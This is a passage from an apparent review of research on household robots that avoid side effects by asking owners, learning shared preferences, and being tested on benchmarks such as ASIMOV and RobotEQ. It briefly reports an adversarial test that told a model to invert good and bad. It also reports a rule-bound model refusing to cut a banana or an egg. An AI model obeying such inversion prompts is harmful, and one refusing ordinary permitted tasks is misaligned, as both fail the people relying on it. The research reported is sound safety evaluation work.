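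Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked did about six percentage points worse than their method. Language models played the users, so the results do not account for real people's patience.

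The method also allows for the chance that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could do so, because acting and then accepting a correction was often less trouble than asking first. Ordinary reasoning models asked less the more they reasoned, whether or not users could correct them. Acting first makes sense for the wrong milk, which the owner can send back, and for the tin while it is still in the kitchen bin, if the owner happens to look. Once the lorry has left, a correction is useless, so the robot needs to ask beforehand.

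### Free, locked and unknown features

All of this requires an estimate of p. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, set out a method that needs neither p nor L. In their example a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Between the robot and the switch are a carpet, which it would dirty by crossing, some boxes, which may contain fragile things, and some doors, which the owner may want left as they are. The robot knows exactly what each action will do, but not which changes the owner allows. It sorts the features of its world into three groups:

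- Free features are those it knows it may change, such as its own position and the switch.
- Locked features are those it knows it must not change.
- Unknown features are those nobody has told it about. At the start, these include the carpet, the boxes and the doors.

Until the owner gives permission, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. The best plan it can make under that restriction is its safely-optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, a standard way of maximising a total subject to constraints:

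maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed in s

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot does so, with later times counting for less. A further constraint keeps these numbers consistent with how the robot's actions change the world.

The safely-optimal policy may be very slow, so it can be worth asking for more freedom. Asking about everything would be, in the paper's words, "unbearably tedious to the user", so the robot works out which answers could change its plan. Its quickest route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the best route moves box b1 out of the way and opens door d2. If b1 is locked too, the robot moves b2 instead, and if both boxes are locked, it walks around the carpet and boxes and opens d2. The carpet, b1, b2 and d2 are therefore relevant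 features. Box b3 and door d3 are irrelevant because the best plan leaves them alone whatever the owner allows. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the principle more generally: the information in an answer has no positive value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

### Choosing the question with the least regret

There may still be more relevant features than the owner has patience for. Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the owner once, to ask about at most k features. It chooses them by imagining an adversary who sets the owner's real wishes so as to make the robot's choice of question look as bad as possible. The maximum regret of asking about a set of features Q is

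MR(Q) = max over Q′ and F of [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)]

where F is the set of features the owner would really let the robot change, Q′ is any other set it could have asked about, and u is the value of the best safe plan after the answer. The robot asks the question whose maximum regret is smallest, which is the minimax-regret query.

Suppose, using invented times, that the robot already knows a safe 20-minute detour. Crossing the carpet would take 5 minutes, opening d2 and moving b1 would take 8, and opening d2 and walking around the boxes would take 12. The robot may ask about one feature.

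| The robot asks about | Worst case | Its route | Route after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carpet | The owner allows the door but not the carpet | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Door d2 | The owner allows the carpet but not the door | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Box b1 | The owner allows the carpet | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

It should ask about the carpet. If it may ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which would leave it at most 4 minutes worse off than asking about the best pair.

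This calculation doesn't depend on how many people would mind a dirty carpet or a moved box, so the method treats shared and personal preferences alike. It protects the owner of a box of old bus tickets as much as the owner of a box of wine glasses, even if the first owner is atypical and triggers no cue. It therefore avoids repeatedly harming the same few people. The drawback is the caution this requires. In the thousand homes, treating every object as locked and asking nothing produces a total loss of 50,000, the largest in the table, although it is spread evenly at 50 per home.

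The guarantee also depends on the robot having sorted its features correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner would let the robot change every feature it considers free. An owner who says "clear the worktop" seems to make everything on the worktop free, including the tin. The robot could then throw the tin away without breaking any constraints.

### Tests on carpets, and a robot with no safe route

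Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a simulated 6 × 6 floor with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot always had a safe route along the edge, and before moving it could ask one question about up to k carpets. Like an exhaustive search, the method always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, but it needed less computation. A faster greedy method, which builds up the question step by step, did about as well when k was small but worse as k grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all of the carpets, even random choices worked well. Careful selection made the most difference when it could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

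In a side experiment, the owner had the same fixed probability of allowing each change. When that probability was very low, asking rarely helped, so it hardly mattered how the robot chose its question. When it was close to 1, the greedy method caught up. Near-universal preferences lie at these two extremes, since nearly everyone either forbids the change or allows it. Choosing questions carefully seems to help mainly between the extremes, where people differ.

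*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts with no safe route, because every route changes something it doesn't have permission to change. The robot asks its owner about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the owner that it can't do the job safely. This time the robot does have a prior, a probability that changing each unknown feature is allowed, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

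One of their examples, put in terms of doors and carpets, has two routes that share a door but cross different carpets. The owner would allow the door with probability 0.5 and each carpet with probability 0.6. Starting with the door takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes. Starting with a carpet takes 2.24, even though the answer is more likely to be yes. The best order depends on the prior. If 90% of owners would allow the door but only 10% would allow either carpet, the robot should begin with the carpets, since two refusals would rule out both routes.

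Computing the exact best order of questions is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues devised two shortcuts that score each feature by how much an answer would help to find a safe plan or show that none exists. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both needed nearly as few questions as the exact method. The pattern was similar on a 10 × 10 floor with 40 carpets, where they compared the shortcuts with an imaginary robot that already knew the owner's answers.

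The prior affects only which question the robot asks first. The robot never changes an unknown feature without permission, however sure it is of the answer. Even if 99.9% of owners let robots cross a doormat, this robot still has to ask. The rule that compares pL, c and q would let it cross, because few owners object and those who do lose little.

Both papers assume that the owner's answer about one feature reveals nothing about another. This simplifies the mathematics but wastes information. Someone who minds a dirty carpet in the hall probably minds one in the bedroom, and someone who has kept one lidless tin may well have kept others.

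### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Zhang's robots know how the world works and lack only permission. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, where some mistakes are permanent. They call such mistakes catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper on the same problem, uses the word for any irreparable harm, so throwing away a keepsake tin would count.

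Most learning algorithms try everything and see what works. Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to explain why this fails. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may never recover, but if it avoids both, it gives up the chance of high reward.

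Their agent can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do in the current situation. It asks whenever its situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is about to take. Otherwise it mostly relies on what it has learned, with an occasional extra request to improve its predictions. This works only if lessons carry over between similar situations, an assumption the paper calls local generalization:

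|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ K‖s − s′‖

Here π(s) is what the mentor would do in situation s, and μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. If the agent is in s but does what the mentor would have done in s′, μ changes by at most K times the distance between s and s′. The paper illustrates this with X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks.

Plaut and colleagues proved that two totals grow more slowly than the number of steps, T: the agent's requests for help and the reward it loses compared with the mentor. Requests and lost reward per step therefore fall towards zero, and the agent becomes nearly self-sufficient without having to learn from disasters. The paper that introduced the catastrophe model had guaranteed only that the agent would avoid catastrophe, not that it would do its job well.

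The guarantee is weak in practice. The bounds grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million steps an agent would ask about 3% of the time in a one-dimensional world and about 53% in a ten-dimensional one. Describing a kitchen takes far more than ten dimensions. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, can measure perfectly how far its situation is from earlier ones, and knows a class of possible strategies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

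Local generalization is also much more plausible for dishes than for keepsakes. A lesson about one plate applies to the next plate, and usually to plates in other homes. But two dented tins may look identical to the robot even though one is a keepsake and the other just held last week's biscuits. The distance between them is then zero but the right actions are opposite, so local generalization fails. Plaut and colleagues would presumably reply that the robot needs a richer description that distinguishes the tins, as they do for X-ray spots whose risk jumps at 3 mm. That description would have to include each tin's history.

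The choice of mentor also matters, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor at the manufacturer would throw the tin away, and the robot would learn to do the same.

### Asking about what the robot does not represent

In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot already has its list of features and that the owner understands that list. But an agent can't ask about a feature it doesn't represent, and a robot's list is unlikely to include whether an object belonged to someone's grandmother. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that robots will usually lack some of what matters to people, because their makers don't know everything that matters or can't collect enough varied data to teach it.

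The objection is weaker for the tin, though, because a robot can ask "May I throw this away?" without any idea why someone might refuse. It needs to represent the object and the planned action, but not the owner's reason. In the 2018 example, the robot does not know what is in the boxes and has no feature for fragile contents, but it can still ask whether it may move box b1, and the owner, who knows what is inside, can say no. But without knowing the reason, a robot cannot tell which objects are worth asking about. In the thousand homes, it would have to ask about everything, which comes to 15,000, instead of using the cue, which comes to 4,500.

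The objection does hold when the robot's description of the world leaves out the thing that matters. Suppose the owner has spread papers across a desk in an order only the owner understands, and the robot's features record which papers are in the room but not how they are arranged. The order is then not classed as free, locked or unknown, so no constraint protects it and the robot never asks about it. The robot can stack the papers neatly and conclude that it has changed nothing important.

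One remedy is to let people introduce new features. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts out unaware of some of the variables its success depends on, and cannot observe them until it learns that they exist. When it does badly, an expert can tell it that a different action would have been better in its last situation. The agent concludes that this is true in at least one situation that looks the same to it, since the last situation may have had features it does not know about. A robot told to keep one tin and discard another that looks the same would have good reason to suspect a difference it can't see. Innes and Lascarides proved that their agent eventually behaves almost optimally, however little it is aware of at first.

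But they assume an expert who knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes mistakes. The expert also holds back until the agent has done badly enough, to avoid interrupting constantly. Waiting is reasonable when the agent can try again, but advice about a keepsake would come after it was lost.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that receives a correction none of its existing features can explain. The robot asks the person to teach the missing feature directly, by guiding it from situations where the feature is strong to situations where it is weak. This took less data than inferring the feature from demonstrations of the whole task, and the learned reward carried over better to new situations. They tested the method on a physical robot arm and in a simulated study with users. It suits features that the robot's raw data contain,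 such as how close its arm is to something, but it is hard to see how anyone could teach a feature like sentimental value by guiding an arm.

Language models may help because they can suggest features nobody programmed, including sentimental value. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that detects which features a person's teaching has left unclear and asks about those. The robot still needs a list of candidate features before it can look for gaps, though a language model can supply it.

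People can also protect things by changing the robot's surroundings instead of teaching it. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have a person make small changes that limit the harm an agent can do but still let it finish its task. They also surveyed people's willingness to make such changes. The owner could put the tin in a drawer the robot never opens, or shut the door of the room with the papers. The robot then needs no feature for the tin or the papers, but the owner has to foresee the danger before the robot starts work.

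## Surveys: how far people agree about homes, belongings and robots

The example of a thousand homes in the previous section assumed that 99% of owners minded a broken dish and that 0.2% of the objects that looked like clutter were keepsakes. Those numbers were invented, and surveys are the obvious way to replace them. Researchers have asked people what counts as common sense, where household objects belong, which possessions they treasure and how much mess they would tolerate from a machine. Most of these questions were not about harm, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how many preferences are near-universal.

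### How common is common sense?

People usually define common sense as what all sensible people know. *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, a project page from CSSLab, a social science laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this definition circular because we recognise sensible people by their common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024) avoided this problem in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* by showing many people many statements and measuring how much they agreed.

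Whiting and Watts gathered 4,407 statements that someone had already judged self-evident, or at least plausible enough to use to persuade others. According to Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a seminar presentation of the study, 1,462 came from people the researchers asked directly, and 1,278 from two collections used to teach AI systems everyday knowledge. The rest were 709 aphorisms, 668 claims from political campaign emails and 290 from news articles. The raters were 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each rated 50 randomly chosen statements, reporting whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each statement.

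The measure combines the two answers. If a share s of the raters agree with a statement, its consensus is

c = 2|s − ½|

which is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Awareness, a, is the share of raters who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The statement's score is √(ac), which is high only when both parts are high. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of its 22 raters, 19 agreed with it and 21 expected others to agree. That makes consensus 73%, awareness 95% and the score 83%. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" won over only 12 of its 21 raters, so its consensus is 14%.

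Scores varied greatly between statements. Nguyen and colleagues found that facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average. Statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life, and literal wording scored higher than figures of speech. Scores also depended on how the researchers obtained the statements. Liu reports that the statements people give as common sense when asked directly differ systematically from those they call common sense in an argument. A survey of household preferences would probably have the same problem. "Do not break people's dishes" is plain and concrete, and would presumably score well. "Respect people's belongings" might score just as well, even though people who agree with it could still disagree about the tin.

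*Common sense is not actually very common*, a press summary, reports that only about 44% of the statements counted as common sense for at least 75% of respondents. When everyone had to agree, the figure fell to 6.6%. Liu says the cut-offs apply to the combined score, so the 75% may be a score rather than a share of people.

Unanimity is also a crude test with so few raters. With 23 raters, a statement that 99% of people accept will fail about a fifth of the time because at least one rater dissents, while a statement that only 90% accept will pass about 9% of the time. The 6.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many statements are near-universal, and the study would have needed hundreds of raters per statement to tell 99% from 95% reliably. Nguyen and colleagues also split the raters into random halves and found that the two halves' scores for the same statements correlated at only 0.60.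 Chance must explain part of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect correlation, since each half had about a dozen raters per statement.

### Agreeing on many things at once

A person can agree with the majority on most statements and still share few complete sets of beliefs with anyone else. To measure this, Whiting and Watts defined "pq common sense", where p is the fraction of people who give the same response to at least a fraction q of the statements. (This p is unrelated to the p in the expected-loss rule.) Because nobody had rated more than 50 statements, they trained a statistical model on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict all nine million possible ratings. They then searched for groups of people with matching answers.

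Liu reports that, in a sample of 50 statements chosen to range from low to high agreement, about 8% of people agreed on a quarter of the statements and close to 0% agreed on half.

The model tended to overestimate agreement, so the true shares may be even smaller than these figures. But they could also be larger, because the sample deliberately included contested statements and the criterion for a match may have been strict. In CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, the model predicted one of four responses, each combining a person's own view with their guess about everyone else's. Two people who both agreed with a statement but guessed differently about others may therefore not have counted as a match.

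The same effect would occur with much less controversial rules. Suppose a robot's makers give it a set of rules about what people want left alone, and that owners who are exceptions to one rule are no more likely to be exceptions to another. The table shows the share of owners who would fit every rule in the set.

| Share of owners who hold each rule | 10 rules | 50 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
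| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost none |

If 100 rules each hold for 99% of owners, and exceptions to different rules are independent, about 63% of owners are an exception to at least one rule. If the same 1% of owners were the exception to every rule, all 100 rules would hold for the other 99%.

The survey gives some reason to think that exceptions are spread fairly evenly across people. Whiting told the university's news service, in an article republished by Knowledge at Wharton, that age, education and political leaning did not significantly affect common sense, although people who were better at reading others' thoughts scored higher. Liu adds that scores varied less between people than between statements. There could still be a small group of very unusual people, but neither finding suggests that a robot could recognise them by age or politics.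 Even a robot with a very good prior is therefore likely to be wrong about at least one preference of most owners. Its makers would do better to treat shared rules as starting assumptions that an owner can correct.

People also misjudge how many others share their views, and the size of the error depends on the subject. CSSLab found that people systematically overestimated how many others agreed about religious statements, but that their estimates for technical statements were almost perfect on average. Klassen and colleagues warned that untrained users leave constraints out of their orders because they expect a machine to have common sense. Owners who wrongly believe that a preference is universal may therefore not tell the robot about it. For example, someone who believes that no sane person would put a cast-iron pan in a dishwasher has no reason to mention the pan, and will be surprised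 if the robot puts it there.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to what people want done in their kitchens. Many of the statements, such as "A grain of sand is very small", are factual, and two people can agree on every fact about a dented tin and still disagree about whether to keep it.

### Where household objects belong

Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) collected judgements much closer to a robot's work for *Housekeep*, a test in which a simulated robot tidies a house without being told what is out of place. To score the robot's tidying, they asked 372 people on Mechanical Turk where household objects belong.

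The study covered 1,799 objects in 268 categories, from salt shakers to dumbbells, and 17 types of room. For each pair of object category and room type, ten people sorted the room's furniture and appliances into three groups: places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it ends up in a messy one, and places where nobody would expect to find it. They also ranked the places in the first two groups. The participants spent 1,633 hours on this.

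A place counted as correct if at least six of the ten people said so. That threshold is far below near-universal agreement, and a sample of ten makes it unreliable. If exactly half of all people thought an object belonged on a particular shelf, at least six of a random ten would say so 38% of the time, and the data would list the shelf as correct.

Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which on the usual scale means roughly 0.2 to 0.6. They calculated this after keeping only the eight judgements in each set of ten that agreed best. Dropping outliers is a sensible way to deal with online workers who click at random, but it can also discard the answers of a careful worker who keeps the bread in the fridge,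 and a robot is likely to get such an owner's preferences wrong.

People agreed more about where to put sports equipment, tools and stationery, which tend to have one obvious place, such as a garage or a desk. They agreed less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in cupboards, on counters, on shelves or in the fridge.

An imaginary robot with perfect knowledge of the survey put every object in a place that the majority had approved, so it scored 100% on the main test. Yet on average only about 65% of the people asked had called a given placement correct. Each test usually involved moving about four objects. If people's disagreements were unrelated from one object to the next, someone would agree with all four placements only about 18% of the time.

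However, participants described an ideally tidy house, and nobody asked them how much they would mind a different one. A person who would have put the jam somewhere else may not object to finding it in the cupboard, so these disagreements probably overstate how often a tidying robot would annoy its owner.

These data are of little use for studying keepsakes, because the objects were digital models without owners or histories. Participants had to assume that everything was clean and fresh, and the researchers removed very small items, such as keychains, by hand. The grandmother's tin would have appeared as a "canister", one of the storage item categories. Ten strangers would have chosen a suitable shelf for it, but they would not have been asked whether to throw it out.

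Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, collected the preferences of more than 1,200 people for arranging groceries on shelves and toys in boxes. People generally wanted salt and pepper in the same place, and were less inclined to put candy with vinegar. For less obvious pairs, Abdo and colleagues expect people to follow different principles, some grouping objects by shape and others by function. Either way of grouping is sensible, so a robot cannot work out from common sense alone which one its owner uses.

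Majority labels hide this sort of variety. RobotEQ, a collection of judgements about how robots should behave, also settles its labels by majority vote, and even the ten participants in its third version disagreed with one another. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of AI common-sense tests in which fresh raters contradicted up to a quarter of the answers marked correct. Some of those answers were no doubt errors, but others may have been one reasonable view among several, and a robot trained on the label alone would have no information about the minority view. Keeping the raw votes would help, because a six-to-four split would give the robot a reason to ask, while a unanimous vote would give it some reason not to.

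### What people treasure

People value some belongings for reasons that nobody could guess from a catalogue picture. For *The Meaning of Things* (1981), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and the sociologist Eugene Rochberg-Halton interviewed more than 300 people from three generations of Chicago-area families about the things in their homes that were special to them. People named furniture, pictures, photographs and many other things, often for reasons to do with memories and other people rather than cost or appearance.

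In *Possessions and the Extended Self* (1988), the consumer researcher Russell Belk argued that people regard their possessions as part of who they are. On this view, when people lose a treasured object against their will, to a burglar for example, it can feel like losing part of themselves.

If that is right, the tin's replacement price is almost no guide to L, the loss its owner would suffer. It also explains why a stranger would struggle to identify a keepsake, since a memory leaves no mark on the object. Cues such as an inscription, a frame or a place on the mantelpiece mostly identify keepsakes that were unlikely to be thrown away anyway.

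The interviews do not reveal what share of clutter-like objects are treasured by their owners, which is the figure the expected-loss rule requires. People who list their special things may mention a sofa, a piano and a wedding photograph, none of which a robot would mistake for clutter. To find the share, a researcher would have to pick out things in people's homes that look like rubbish and ask the owners which they would mind losing.

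In the thousand homes, discarding every clutter-like object did as much harm as breaking one dish per home when 0.132% of those objects were keepsakes. With 50 such objects in each home, this comes to 66 keepsakes, or about one for every 15 homes, which seems a low threshold. If every second home had just one keepsake among its clutter-like objects, the rate would be 1%, and discarding them all would do more than seven times as much harm as breaking the dishes.

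The estimate still uses the invented figure of 300 for each keepsake, fifteen times the loss from a dish. Some owners would find this far too low for the tin, while others would forget the loss within days. If the average were only 40, twice the loss from a dish, the threshold would rise to about one keepsake in every two homes, which is much harder to be sure of.

### Attitudes to robots that make mistakes

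Owners seem to care about being consulted. Abdo and colleagues cite a study by Pantofaru and others, which found that people had strong feelings about robots organising their personal items, and take this to suggest that a robot should let people decide where to store such things. If people want a say in storage, they presumably also want one before a robot throws anything away, which is more serious.

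But the same paper calls it highly impractical for a robot to keep asking its owner about preferences. People may well want a say in every decision and also want the robot to stop asking. L and q from the previous section would then both be high.

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a conference talk (Saisubramanian, 2021), describes two public surveys about side effects that Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein conducted in 2021. They invited 300 of the 500 people who had completed a preliminary questionnaire on Mechanical Turk to take both surveys, and each survey produced 183 valid responses. One was about a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that takes potholes too fast and brakes harshly at stop signs. None of these side effects was critical to safety.

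Respondents differed in how far they tolerated side effects, and their tolerance depended on severity. They would put up with mild to moderate side effects but wanted the system to minimize them. They were also generally willing to let it work less efficiently to avoid them. They were more positive about this for the car, since human drivers also take a longer route to avoid a bumpy road.

The preference for dry walls is presumably near-universal, but people differed in how much a wet wall mattered to them. An owner who has just had the room papered will mind more than one who can simply wipe the wall. So an agent still has to learn each user's tolerance, even when the preference is shared. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) give the example of a robot that can push a box without dirtying a rug only by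 taking ten times as long, in which case the user may prefer some dirt on the rug.

Respondents were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking out areas where the machine could operate safely or rearranging their surroundings. Saisubramanian describes feedback as the simplest of these. This willingness is encouraging for any robot that has to ask questions, but the survey may overstate it. People who fill in questionnaires for money are probably more patient with questions than the average owner, and agreeing in principle to give feedback is easier than answering dozens of questions a week.

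The survey also asked respondents only to imagine damage, and most people could wipe off or forget the kind it described. It doesn't show how they would feel about a loss they could not repair, and people don't always predict such feelings well. An owner might tick "low tolerance" for a splash that then didn't bother them, or never think of the tin until they looked for it and found it gone.

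## Experiments: whether AI systems know and respect shared preferences

On the simple view, a robot's makers can supply near-universal preferences in advance, using data about people in general. They no longer have to collect most of that data themselves, because large AI models learn from text and pictures that cover more kitchen accidents than any engineer could list. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how many shared preferences these models learn this way, and whether the models apply them when choosing an action.

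### Questions made from hospital records

In March 2025, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a set of test questions about common-sense constraints that are too numerous to write down (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, and it should carry a wine glass upright.

Staging dangerous scenes with real robots would be unsafe, so the researchers generated most of them. They started with ordinary video frames from homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, proposed an addition that would make each scene riskier, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it. Gemini then wrote several contexts for each picture, with instructions that would have good, bad or neutral results. For example, using the chainsaw on a table leg is appropriate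 for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dining table.

Other questions came from the injury reports of about 100 American emergency departments. Gemini retold the reports, mostly from the injured person's point of view. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. Smaller sets contained hand-made photo questions and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

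People then voted on which instructions were undesirable. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the labels. Guessing scores about 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% with no further guidance. On the hospital questions, it scored about 90%, as did OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini had an advantage because it had generated most of the questions, but GPT-4 Turbo's similar score suggests this did not matter much. General-purpose models could therefore already predict most of the judgments these voters agreed on.

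### What written rules add

Sermanet and colleagues also compared 339 "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that go at the start of a model's instructions. People wrote some of these, including Asimov's laws, and Gemini generated others from the risky scenes. Gemini then improved the generated constitutions by inventing situations in which a rule would fail and amending the rule to cover them.

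The researchers tested each constitution under two conditions. In the normal condition, the model judged whether an instruction broke the rules. In the adversarial condition, they first told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying any constitution it had.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
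| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The best result Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3%, is the average of the two conditions in the last row. In the normal condition, even the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Those words contain no information about chainsaws or mandolines, so the model must have supplied it. The sampling error on 1,140 labels is about two percentage points either way, so the ranking of the better constitutions is hard to trust. The model without rules also had to answer a vaguer question, whether an instruction was desirable, which may account for part of its lower score.

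The long constitution had a much larger effect in the adversarial condition. This makes it useful protection against a model with corrupted values, but the robot that breaks a dish while wiping a shelf does not have corrupted values.

Rules can also produce new mistakes. In a live demonstration over a video call, a model with a generated constitution objected to cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because another protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana objection a failure of common sense but regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

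One of the generated constitutions includes rules to respect other people's property and to keep the robot's workspace organised. A robot trying to follow both rules could still throw out the grandmother's tin if it classified the tin as mess rather than property.

### A majority vote on good behaviour

Most ASIMOV questions concern danger. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of expectations, including privacy, politeness, personal space and who should go first. In its example, a robot that lacks this knowledge is asked for a cup of water and brings it in somebody else's glass.

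RobotEQ, released in May 2026, has 2,035 scenes from a robot's point of view, 223 of them real photographs and the rest generated. For each scene, an AI model proposed things the robot might do next. Three annotators labelled each behaviour as proper, improper or invalid, and the majority decided. Experts reviewed the labels and could discard behaviours on which annotators disagreed too much. The researchers also removed behaviours that someone could judge without seeing the picture. This left 3,171 questions, and "proper" is the right answer to 63% of them.

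Because of that imbalance, a model could get 63% right by approving everything, so Fang and colleagues rely mainly on macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a category's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and macro-F1 averages the scores for "proper" and "improper". The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 73.9, and people scored 89.6. GPT-5.5 did well on politeness and privacy. Most models had trouble with sensitivity, the paper's term for responding to people's feelings and unspoken needs.

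A majority label measures a shared expectation by construction. Suppose 60% of people think a behaviour is proper and 40% object. A majority of three random annotators will label it proper 65% of the time, and a model that predicts the objection will then be marked wrong. If 90% approve, the label will be "proper" 97% of the time. Both behaviours can get the same label, although the first would upset 40% of people and the second only 10%.

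The test also cannot reward knowledge of an individual's preferences. The annotators judged scenes with strangers in them, so they could not have known that a particular owner minds having the curtains drawn. A model that correctly predicted this owner's objection would lose the point.

The choice of annotators probably made the labels look more settled than they are. Fang and colleagues gave candidates 20 practice questions and hired the seven who scored best against the majority answers, as adjusted by an expert. This can exclude careful people with unusual views, as can dropping outliers from the Housekeep data. Even so, the human test-takers agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 82% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so about 72% of the time. The gap between them is about 10 points, compared with about 16 points in macro-F1 when both are scored against the majority answer.

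Some of GPT-5.5's errors look like positions a sensible person could hold. In one scene, children in a pharmacy are reaching for dangerous drugs. GPT-5.5 approved of a robot moving in front of the shelf and blocking their hands with its body, while the annotators wanted a gentler approach. Plenty of parents would side with the model. In another scene, visitors to a counsellor have quarrelled and fallen silent. GPT-5.5 answered that the robot should keep still, but the annotators wanted it to help. These preferences seem closer to group norms than to the wish not to have dishes broken, so a score of 73.9 doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 doesn't know a quarter of what nearly everyone wants.

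### From knowing to acting

To act on a shared preference, a robot also has to notice that it applies, predict what its own action will do, and choose a different action if necessary. ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of DeepMind's test, tests some of these steps separately. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote 319 new scenarios from hospital reports, had five people answer questions about each, and dropped those on which the five disagreed too much.

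In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case. The model first picks the most likely injury from four options and estimates its severity. It is then given a possible action, such as telling the grandmother at once, and predicts whether that action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging an action's effect was 74%. Some of the errors were presumably harmless, since an answer of "reduces" is still roughly correct when people answered "eliminates". But the best model correctly predicted how severe the most likely injury would be after the action only 66% of the time, and a robot needs that kind of prediction to choose between actions.

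The models were also worse at recognising danger on video than in written scenarios. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. A written scenario mentions the pill because it is relevant, but a robot's camera also records irrelevant details such as the wallpaper.

Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 gives the model a picture and a rule, such as that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg or must not touch anything hot. The model has to point to objects the robot can safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of attempts broke the rule. These limits are specific to a particular robot, so knowing what people in general want would not be enough to infer them. But the instructions stated the rule, so the failures came from applying it to the picture.

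Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples to list the objects in the picture and check each against the rule before answering. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the major models. Because so few examples were enough, the results suggest that the model already had most of the knowledge and needed to learn to use it more consistently.

RobotEQ can be used to compare how well the same models judge and choose. Besides the questions about behaviour, it has 3,300 questions in which the model must select suitable places or paths from four marked in the picture. These selection questions are scored by macro-F1.

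| Who answered | Judging a behaviour | Choosing a place or path |
|---|---|---|
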